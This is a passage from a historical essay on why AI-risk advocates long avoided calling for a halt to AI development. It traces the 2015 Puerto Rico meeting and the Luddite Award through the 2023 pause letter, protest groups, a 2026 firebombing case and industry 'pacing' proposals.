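The organisers became wary of reporters after Musk spoke at MIT in the autumn of 2014. He had talked about space exploration for an hour when a student asked him about AI. He replied in part that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and according to Tegmark most of the media reported nothing else. Tegmark decided that journalists had an incentive to play up divisions, while he was trying to build a consensus. He and his colleagues therefore barred journalists from the Puerto Rico meeting and imposed the Chatham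 House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. A LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, adds that the institute didn't make the meeting public until it was over. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the reason as "candid and constructive discussions".

The organisers were plainly managing their reputation when they banned journalists, but the harm they described was that researchers would read one another's most provocative remarks out of context and quarrel. Tegmark doesn't mention Luddites when he explains the ban, but he does write that many researchers began to feel comfortable with AI safety once they saw how many of their peers were interested. This suggests that the whole subject had made them uneasy, and a proposal to stop AI research would presumably have made them more uneasy.

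In a private phone call on 27 December, a week before the meeting, Musk told Tegmark that he didn't think his planned donation would work. He feared that a safety research programme would create a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would carry on while only professing to care about safety. Tegmark answered that the programme would make the topic mainstream and bring more AI researchers into it. Musk then emailed to offer $5 million, and in the same message suggested $10 million.

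Musk's objection is serious, and someone who wanted to slow AI down might well have made it. But in Tegmark's account, neither man suggested slowing down, even in private. This is only moderate evidence that the organisers weren't hiding a wish for a halt, because Tegmark was writing for the public and chose what to include.

### The wording of the letter

Almost everyone at the meeting signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The first of its four paragraphs reviews the field's successes. The second calls the potential benefits "huge", suggests that they might include the end of disease and poverty, and recommends research on how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". "Pitfalls" is the strongest word for danger in the letter, which doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence or use the word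 "risk".

The signatories made one recommendation, for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They called the systems "increasingly capable", which presumes continued progress. They also wanted work "not only on making AI more capable, but also" on its benefit to society, so capability research would carry on as before. The summary in the institute's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), follows the same pattern.

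More than 8,000 people signed the letter. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. It also includes Goertzel, Hibbard and Yudkowsky. These three had spent years disagreeing about whether AI needed a proof of safety, a political movement or neither, so a letter they could all sign can't have committed them to much. AI Magazine, which AI researchers read, later printed the letter under the names of Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), with DeepMind's three founders among the ten authors.

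One would expect this wording from people who feared sounding like Joy, but equally from people who wanted AI researchers to work on safety and knew that hardly anyone else could do it. Asking researchers to stop their work is a poor way to recruit them. A request to slow down would probably have lost the company founders, and certainly Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself.

Anthony Aguirre, another of the institute's founders, later gave a different reason for the change in tone between 2015 and 2023, when the institute published a letter he had helped draft, calling for a pause. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, an article in Bloomberg Businessweek, he recalled a positive and collegial mood in Puerto Rico: "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another." He said this after the institute had changed its position, and it understates the competition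 in 2015 a little, since Google had bought DeepMind for about $650 million a year before the meeting. Still, nobody in 2015 had an AI close to human ability across the board, and there was no particular system that a pause would have stopped.

### Gates sides with Joy's worry

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, spoke more plainly than the letter's signatories. In a January 2015 interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, he placed himself closer to Musk and Bill Joy than to Google on the dangers of AI. But he did not share Joy's remedy, and said he was not among those who wanted to stop the work or slow it down.

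Gates could have named only Musk, but he also named Joy, so he can't have thought that the old connection with Kaczynski made agreeing with Joy very embarrassing. His refusal to endorse a slowdown looks a bit like the "I'm no Luddite, but" of earlier decades. However, Gates had made his career and fortune in software, and nothing suggests that he secretly favoured a halt. Like Joy, he was too well established for his example to reveal much about junior researchers.

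### The award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation. Every year it gave a mock prize, the Luddite Award, to whoever had done most to hold innovation back. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, the main winner for 2014 was a group of state governments that had banned Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers. Musk himself was nominated the following year.

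On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its Luddite Award. The first was "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, "even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) also lists Bill Gates among them. ITIF also nominated advocates of a ban on "killer robots", including Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

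The other eight had little to do with superintelligence:

- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence plate readers
- Ohio and other states, for banning red light cameras
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing passengers
- the American paper industry, for opposing electronic labelling
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences
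- Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science"
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food.

Most of these nominees had restricted a technology or lobbied against one. The AI alarmists had only talked, but ITIF defined "Luddite" broadly enough to include them. In its summary of the nominations, ITIF wrote that neo-Luddites had given up sledgehammers for "something much more powerful: bad ideas", which they used to persuade policymakers and the public that innovation causes problems.

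The public chose the winner in an online poll that ran for about a month. On 19 January 2016 ITIF (2016) announced that the AI alarmists had come first with 27 percent of the vote, but it gave no number of voters and no figures for the other nine candidates. An even split would have given each candidate 10 percent, so the alarmists did well. The result is poor evidence of what the public thought about AI, because anyone could vote and Musk and Hawking were probably the most famous people on the ballot.

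Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, argued that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frighten policymakers and the public, eroding support for AI research, which he expected to raise productivity and wages. IBTimes UK quoted the nominee report as saying it was premature to worry about "Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

Atkinson knew that the people he was criticising did not want to stop AI research. In June 2015 he had debated Russell and Nate Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at an event his own foundation hosted. InsideSources reported that none of the panellists argued against AI research, and that Atkinson told them off for statements that "suggest to the media that we could all die". Soares replied that even a five percent chance of wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal", though he granted that much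 of the coverage was sensational and said it was hard to appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator. *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF's account of the debate, ends with a joke about the heroine of *Terminator*.

At that debate Atkinson had also supported work on safety precautions. He objected to how people talked about the danger, because he thought too much talk of doomsday could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that would halt progress. Rip had found this fear of the public's fear among nanotechnologists, and Tegmark had a version of it too. Both Tegmark and Atkinson regretted the publicity that Musk's remark about the demon received, but Tegmark blamed the journalists and Atkinson blamed Musk.

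When he announced the result, Atkinson said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. He called it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. But he faulted them for giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. By that standard, someone who loves technology, funds it and wants more of it can still deserve the award for alarming other people.

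### Russell's reply

On 24 December, before the vote had finished, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They called the charge "bizarre", since thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the work that ITIF was attacking. They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the study of computing and control, had also warned that superhuman machines could be a problem. They wrote that if Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning."

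This is an effective reply to the name "Luddite", but like Brown and Duguid's defence of Joy in 2000, it depends on what these men had built. The writer at Gizmodo Australia made a similar distinction, saying that the last seven nominations "make sense" but objecting to the two about AI. ACM Ubiquity's reply, subtitled "Not all innovation is good", questioned the award itself.

Russell and Tegmark then denied that they wanted less AI. The goal of their movement, they wrote, was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation" by keeping AI beneficial. They warned that accidents might otherwise shake public confidence and slow the field, and gave the stock market's "Flash Crash" as an example of such a failure. Russell and Tegmark treated the risk of a backlash as a reason to study the danger, whereas Atkinson, who also feared a backlash, wanted less talk of danger.

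They also disputed his prediction about money. AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years when the debate heated up, including a billion dollars for a new research organisation called OpenAI, with a large share from Musk. These figures count against the claim that warnings were drying up funds, but they don't show that the warnings had no effect, because investors were also responding to rapid progress in the technology and might have spent even more without them.

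The denial about slowing down fits fear of association better than anything else in this episode. Someone called Russell and Tegmark Luddites, and they answered that they had no wish to slow anything. But they were also correcting a mistake. Their answer in December agreed with the open letter they had signed in January, and the award can't have influenced the letter's wording, because the letter appeared eleven months before the nominations. The denial would be strong evidence of fear only if there were some sign that either man had wanted a slowdown and kept quiet about it.

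### The nominees who did ask for a ban

Russell and Tegmark did defend a different kind of ban, one on offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands of AI researchers had signed a second open letter in 2015 opposing these weapons, and ITIF thought that stopping them would harm both AI research and national security. Russell and Tegmark replied that biologists and chemists had supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that both sciences had flourished since. Joy had cited the same treaties, but Russell and Tegmark's use of them is closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

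ITIF's ballot therefore contained two groups worried about AI, one that wanted a ban and one that didn't. Both were called Luddites, and the group that didn't want a ban won. The comparison is rough, because the proposed ban covered only weapons, Hawking belonged to both groups, and the press sometimes treated them as one group. The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* counted the signatories of an open letter among the winners, and Gizmodo Australia named Gates as a signatory of the January letter, although he isn't on the institute's list of prominent ones. Even so, people who warned about AI were called Luddites even when they chose their words carefully.

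The organisers couldn't have known this in January 2015, so they may still have been acting cautiously, even though the precaution failed. If so, they had AI researchers in mind rather than a think tank in Washington, and the letter succeeded with researchers. The institute's list of prominent signatories even includes graduate students, such as Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, alongside the heads of major laboratories. Signing could hardly have damaged a student's career when LeCun and Hassabis had signed too. A call for a halt would not have protected students in this way, because the people running the laboratories were the ones who would have had to stop.

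## The return of calls to halt AI, 2022 to 2026

The heads of the big AI laboratories could sign the open letter of 2015 because nobody was asking them to stop. By 2022, some people in the same circles thought the obvious thing to do was to ask the laboratories to stop, or at least slow down, and they began to discuss publicly why hardly anyone had tried.

### Two accounts of the silence

In August 2022, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (also known as "Why Not Slow AI Progress?") on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared the AI field to a world where oil companies and environmentalists go to the same parties. DeepMind and OpenAI employed two of the largest safety teams while they raced to build more powerful systems. People who worried about AI had helped found both companies and Anthropic, which had raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists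 (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

Alexander's main reason for not attacking the companies was that they were in a race. A shaming campaign would work best on the companies susceptible to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, firms that cared less about safety would take the lead. He illustrated this with made-up dates, asking whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build a superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build one in 2044. Regulation could slow all the American companies at once, but then China might build one in 2048. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2001, without the names. When Alexander called an agreement with China really hard, policy experts asked him whether it was harder than making a superintelligence safe, and he admitted that this was a good answer.

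He also thought the companies had been good allies. They paid for safety research and gave safety teams access to their latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly, but they might come to see the movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, "as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life", if it tried to stop their work. This worry is about reputation, though Alexander never mentioned Luddites. He brought up extremism once, to rule out anything violent or illegal because it would be the best way to lose all support immediately.

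In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published a longer list in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She repeated Alexander's reasons, added other opinions she had heard, and then described motives that people would be less willing to defend.

| Reason for not trying to slow AI | Who reported it | About reputation, Luddism or extremism? |
|---|---|---|
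| Careless companies or countries would take the lead | Both | No |
| Worldwide agreement is too hard | Both | No |
| AI companies would stop helping with safety | Both | Partly |
| AI researchers would see safety advocates as enemies | Both | Yes, reputation |
| It is painful to be on the side of "Luddism" | Grace | Yes, Luddism |
| "Slowing down" brings sabotage or terrorism to mind | Grace | Yes, extremism |
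| The topic had become nearly taboo | Grace | Possibly |
| Getting in the way of other people's projects is uncomfortable | Grace | Possibly |
| Regulators don't understand advanced AI | Grace | No |
| A delay would be too short to matter | Grace | No |
| Fast progress now may be safer | Grace | No |
| Advanced AI would reduce other dangers | Grace | No |
| People want to live to see the benefits | Grace | No |
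| Working out how to build a mind is fascinating | Grace | No |

Grace wrote that people with a heartfelt appreciation of what technology has done for humanity can find it painful to be even superficially on the Luddites' side. This discomfort is more personal than a worry about public relations, since they would feel it even if nobody else ever heard their opinion. Her remark about terrorism raises a different problem. People who first picture a bomb stop thinking about the subject before they get to duller options, such as asking laboratories to agree on when to pause.

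This is good evidence because Grace wrote it before calls for a halt had become respectable, so she wasn't excusing a silence that had become embarrassing. But she wanted to persuade readers that the reasons for inaction were poor, and unflattering motives helped her argument. She also warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community.

She quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail because everyone likes new technology. He added that the campaign would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Byrnes thus both made the infeasibility argument and feared the label, and neither needs to have been a cover for the other.

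The same mixture appears in an online discussion among effective altruists. One participant openly expressed the fear of association, writing that AI researchers knew how much harm uninformed technophobia had done, for example to genetically modified crops, and that it was important not to be confused with technophobes. But the same person also estimated that money and effort did at least hundreds of times more good in safety research than in changing the speed of AI, which is reason enough not to work on the speed. Another participant pointed out that anyone really trying to slow AI down wouldn't announce it on a public forum.

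*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander on Grace's site AI Impacts, offered a simpler explanation. It argues that safety researchers and the people building AI both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for reaching it. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AGI safe. On this view, safety researchers resemble people who want cleaner oil wells, so it is no surprise that they don't campaign against oil. This explanation fits More and the young Yudkowsky very well, but is less convincing for people who thought AI would probably kill everyone, since they could expect a utopia only if somebody first made AGI safe.

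### Grace's case against the infeasibility argument

Grace thought people had written off a slowdown too quickly. They were willing to take on the enormous difficulties of designing a safe superintelligence, but treated the difficulty of getting people to agree as a reason to give up. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back, including human cloning and the genetic modification of humans, which hardly any country pursues even without an explicit agreement to refrain. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These are better precedents than Japan's abandonment of guns, though none of these technologies offered as much money or military power as AI does.

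Grace also examined the arms race that critics of a slowdown took for granted. In her version, two players each have ten units of wealth and must decide whether to build a weapon that costs one unit. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other has, so each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Grace then changed the game so that building might also destroy everyone.

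Suppose the chance of destruction is one half. If the rival builds, a player can expect to lose six units by building too and ten by holding back, so building is better. If the rival holds back, building loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, and if both hold back, neither has a reason to change.

Let *p* be the chance that building destroys everyone. Building alone is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, which is negative once *p* is above 45%. If a rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90%. With these payoffs, players should always race if the risk is below 45% and never race if it is above 90%. Between those figures, whether they should race depends on what they expect each other to do.

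In that middle range, a player's best choice depends on how much they trust the rival. At a risk of 50%, a player should hold back only if the rival is at least 80% likely to do the same. Grace's numbers were invented, as she said, but the game shows why inspections matter, since they can turn a race into a stable agreement without changing how dangerous anyone thinks AI is.

She also answered the charge of Luddism directly. If AGI is likely to destroy the world, she wrote, leaving it out of a technological utopia is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste. This is a good answer for people who already accept the danger, but it doesn't settle the matter for anyone else, because whether opposing AGI is Luddite depends on whether AGI is that dangerous.

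### The pause letter and the TIME article

Three months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the letter that Anthony Aguirre had helped to draft, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

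Stuart Russell signed too. In 2015 he and Tegmark had answered the Luddite Award by writing that their goal was "not to slow down AI research". The new letter asked for a slowdown in its first lines, though it still included a reassurance that its signatories wanted only a step back from the race to ever larger models, not a pause on AI in general.

No leading laboratory paused. Some opponents repeated the points about China and careless competitors, and others thought a pause would damage safety research. One argued that alignment research would stall without new systems to test and that plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy, and feared that progress would jump when the pause ended. This objection is reasonable if researchers would do nothing useful during a pause, but in 2023 they had barely begun to understand the systems they already had.

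Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. The year before, in a passage that Grace quotes, he had written that humanity couldn't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips were everywhere. He thought restraint by the leading companies would only delay catastrophe unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

On 29 March 2023 he proposed roughly that halt in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of chips, track every such chip sold, and set a limit on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit over time, as better algorithms made it possible to do more with less computing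 power.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had told anyone who claimed to be able to stop Moore's law to get rid of nuclear weapons first. Now his own plan depended on controlling chips. He still thought a halt was politically unlikely, but he had become so pessimistic about going ahead with AI that trying for a halt looked like the better choice.

Readers remembered the passage about countries that stayed outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Social media users soon described this as a demand to bomb data centres, and critics called it incitement to violence.

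He replied that he meant states enforcing a treaty, and that he opposed violence by individuals. Every law ultimately rests on force, he argued, and an honest writer should say so instead of hiding a policy's consequences behind euphemisms. The distinction is sound, and Bostrom had proposed something similar for nanotechnology in 2002 without causing a scandal, but it doesn't answer every objection. An airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty is an act of war, and nuclear war is one of the disasters that people concerned about extinction want to prevent.

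In 2012 Yudkowsky wanted moderators to delete talk of violence on LessWrong, partly because it "makes LW look bad". In 2023 he included the airstrike despite its association with violence, because he preferred to be explicit about what his policy required, and he was prepared for the headlines.

### Protest groups and Thiel's antichrist

Activists now formed the kind of public movement that Yudkowsky had advised against in 2008. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, uses lawful protest and lobbying to campaign for an international pause on the most powerful systems. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Both groups describe themselves as non-violent.

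In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went further than its pause letter. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on LessWrong, divides the community into those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and those who don't want to race at all. People in the first group usually think superintelligence is inevitable, for example because of capitalism or China, and that their own company or country should build it first.

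The second group had also begun looking for allies outside the community. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base of support to get what it wants, and describes a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office.

The accusation of being a Luddite also returned, in a much stronger form. In September and October 2025 the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. According to recordings that the Washington Post obtained, he said that in the twenty-first century the Antichrist is "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

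Thiel theorized that such a figure would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and then offer people safety under a single world government. Part of this is the ordinary libertarian argument that a worldwide halt would need a powerful authority to enforce it. Hal Finney had complained about the dangers of worldwide monitoring in his answer to Joy in 2000. The theology adds only the suggestion that people who warn of disaster are evil.

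Yudkowsky was an unlikely person to call a Luddite, since he had spent his youth trying to bring about superintelligence and still hoped that humanity would one day have it. Thiel knew this, having funded his research as a major donor to the Singularity Institute. Extropians were unlikely to be mistaken for Luddites in the 1990s, but by 2025 even a transhumanist could be called one for asking for a halt to AI.

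### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a security gate on fire, and security staff put the fire out. Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles from the house.

Prosecutors allege that surveillance video shows him at the house. They say that less than an hour later he went to the headquarters, where he told the guards that he meant to set the place on fire and kill the people in it. According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), he was holding a jug of kerosene when police arrested him.

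Prosecutors say he was also carrying a document in which he wrote of humanity's "impending extinction" at the hands of AI. They say he also used it to threaten Altman, list the names and addresses of AI executives, and encourage others to continue his work. An FBI official quoted in El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026) called the attack planned and targeted.

California charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and with attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports a possible sentence of 19 years to life and notes that officials hadn't said whether Altman was at home. Federal prosecutors charged him with damaging property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes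 firebombs in American law. The first charge carries five to 20 years and the second up to ten, according to the Department of Justice's *Texas man faces multiple federal charges* (2026), which notes that he is presumed innocent.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Gold reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail* that his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best". Ward accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to please a billionaire. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she told journalists he had a history of autism and mental illness. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, denied overcharging him and said she would have done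 the same for any resident of the city.

In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that a young woman had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing of any attack could have made it.

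By the hearing on 8 July, no court had ruled on what Moreno-Gama did or why. The court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers weren't asking for it at that stage. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

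Moreno-Gama had been a member of PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum. His membership shows that he had come across people who wanted to stop AI by lawful means, but not that he had any role in the organisation, since anyone could join the server. Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger. If so, he knew of such measures, and prosecutors allege that he then turned to a firebomb anyway.

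### Whether warnings make people violent

This was close to what members of LessWrong had feared in 2012, when they argued about whether talk of extinction would lead someone to attack an AI researcher. Critics now said that such talk had led to an attack, and some blamed the ideas themselves, as the opinion article in Dossier did.

One answer to the charge that warnings of extinction are incitement is that the heads of AI companies have given them too, so the charge would also apply to the companies. In his 2022 essay, Alexander quotes Altman as saying around the founding of OpenAI that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In May 2023 Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

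In a blog post after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and young son, and suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker earlier that week might have played a part. He didn't put the blame mainly on the safety movement, and he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

Defenders of the warnings can also point out that almost none of the millions of people who have heard them have attacked anybody, but this doesn't show that the warnings cause no violence. If a warning reaches 100 million people and raises each person's chance of committing an attack by one in 50 million, it leads to two more attacks on average, even though practically everyone who hears it remains peaceful. The critics could therefore be right that warnings cause some violence, even though the defenders are right that the warnings don't call for it.

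The risk that a warning about AI will provoke violence may not be reason enough to withhold it. Few people would want doctors to keep quiet about a real epidemic because the news might frighten somebody into attacking a laboratory. But a warning that also offers something lawful to do is less likely to leave a desperate listener thinking that violence is the only option. Zvi Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky both published condemnations of violence in 2026, and Yudkowsky argued that only law could bring about the halt he wanted.

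For the same reason, it may be dangerous to tell people that superintelligence is inevitable. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone and that no vote or treaty can stop it has lost the usual reasons for patience. Kaczynski called for revolution because he was convinced that no reform could save people's freedom. Industry leaders and investors who say that nobody can stop AI don't intend to encourage attacks, and a person who really believed them would conclude that a firebomb couldn't stop it either. But despairing people don't always reason that far. If this is right, PauseAI's petitions and marches probably make violence a little less likely, because they give frightened people something else to do.

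In their 2015 study *A False Dichotomy?*, Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 terrorists who acted alone with a similar number who belonged to groups. About a third of the lone attackers had a history of mental illness, compared with fewer than one in 25 of the group members. Corner and Gill thought it a mistake to choose between illness and ideology, since an attacker can have both. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, fear of AI could still have determined where he went.

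In *Stop the Machines* (2025), the political scientist Mauro Lubrano traces violent opposition to technology mainly to insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. These movements reject industrial society as a whole, as Kaczynski did. Most people who worry about superintelligence don't, and many want more vaccines, nuclear power and space travel. Their ideas have a different history from those behind most earlier attacks on scientists, so the earlier attacks are an uncertain guide to what will happen next.

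### The calls to slow down after the attack

In the spring of 2026, a man was charged with trying to kill the AI industry's best-known executive. He had allegedly written about extinction and had belonged to a forum run by people who wanted a pause in AI development. If an association with violence could discredit the case for slowing AI, this one should have.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. The blog post *America First* describes the discussion around the letter as a debate over whether to slow AI progress so that alignment research, and perhaps the economy, could catch up. OpenAI's endorsement came three months after somebody attacked its chief executive's home.

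The employers' approval made signing less risky for the employees in 2026, just as graduate students could safely sign the letter of 2015 because the heads of the laboratories had signed it. The signatures show that it had become respectable for an AI company to discuss a slowdown, which it hadn't been when Grace wrote, but they aren't evidence that junior researchers had lost their fear of standing out.

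On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

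Joy had asked companies in 2000 to open their research to inspection, and few people in the industry had taken him seriously. Now two of the leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators inspect their work. But evaluation alone doesn't slow development, and "pacing" is a gentler word than "pause" or "halt". Executives may have chosen it to distance themselves from PauseAI and the attack. They may equally have chosen it because it accurately described what they wanted, which was to keep building, but more slowly.

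Commercial interest is another possible motive. In 2022 Alexander had imagined rules under which only three big companies could work on AGI, and only slowly and carefully. He thought such rules would satisfy the alignment community and delight the three companies. A slowdown that the leading companies design for themselves could protect their lead, whether or not it improved safety.

The argument that a halt is infeasible was changing as well. *America First* claims in its subtitle that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow AI down alone. People usually insist on a global agreement because they fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States, so if China is far enough behind, the United States has time to slow down. The length of that lead is uncertain, and a slowdown would use it up. Still, a single government could enforce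 a halt that depends on a few companies in one country, whereas a halt seemed hopeless in 2001 because of the lone hacker in a basement.

Others in the safety community argued for restraint without apology. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the EA Forum, calls the basic argument obvious: safety research takes time, and if each generation of AI arrives before researchers know how to make it safe, humanity will be destroyed. Using AI to do the safety research would speed it up, but the amount of time available would still matter.

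The public had favoured slowing AI development for years. In a 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent of American voters preferred to slow it down and 8 percent to speed it up. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Both organisations favour tighter control of AI, and respondents may not feel strongly about the answers they gave, but the majorities are large. Alexander and Byrnes had worried about what AI researchers would think of a campaign to slow AI, and may have mistaken the researchers' opinion for the public's.

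To find out whether the attack changed public opinion, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after 10 April 2026. Experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) give some idea of what to expect. The researchers described fictional animal rights and climate movements to American volunteers. When one faction used extreme tactics, such as violence or destroying property, the volunteers became more willing to support a moderate faction in the same movement, because it looked reasonable by comparison.

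That result suggests that a firebombing need not discredit a peaceful petition, provided the public can tell the petitioners from the attacker. It does not justify violence, since Simpson and his colleagues measured opinions about imaginary groups, not the effects of real attacks. Omar Wasow's study of American protests in the 1960s suggests that violence can harm a cause. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968 by between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points, possibly enough to decide the election.
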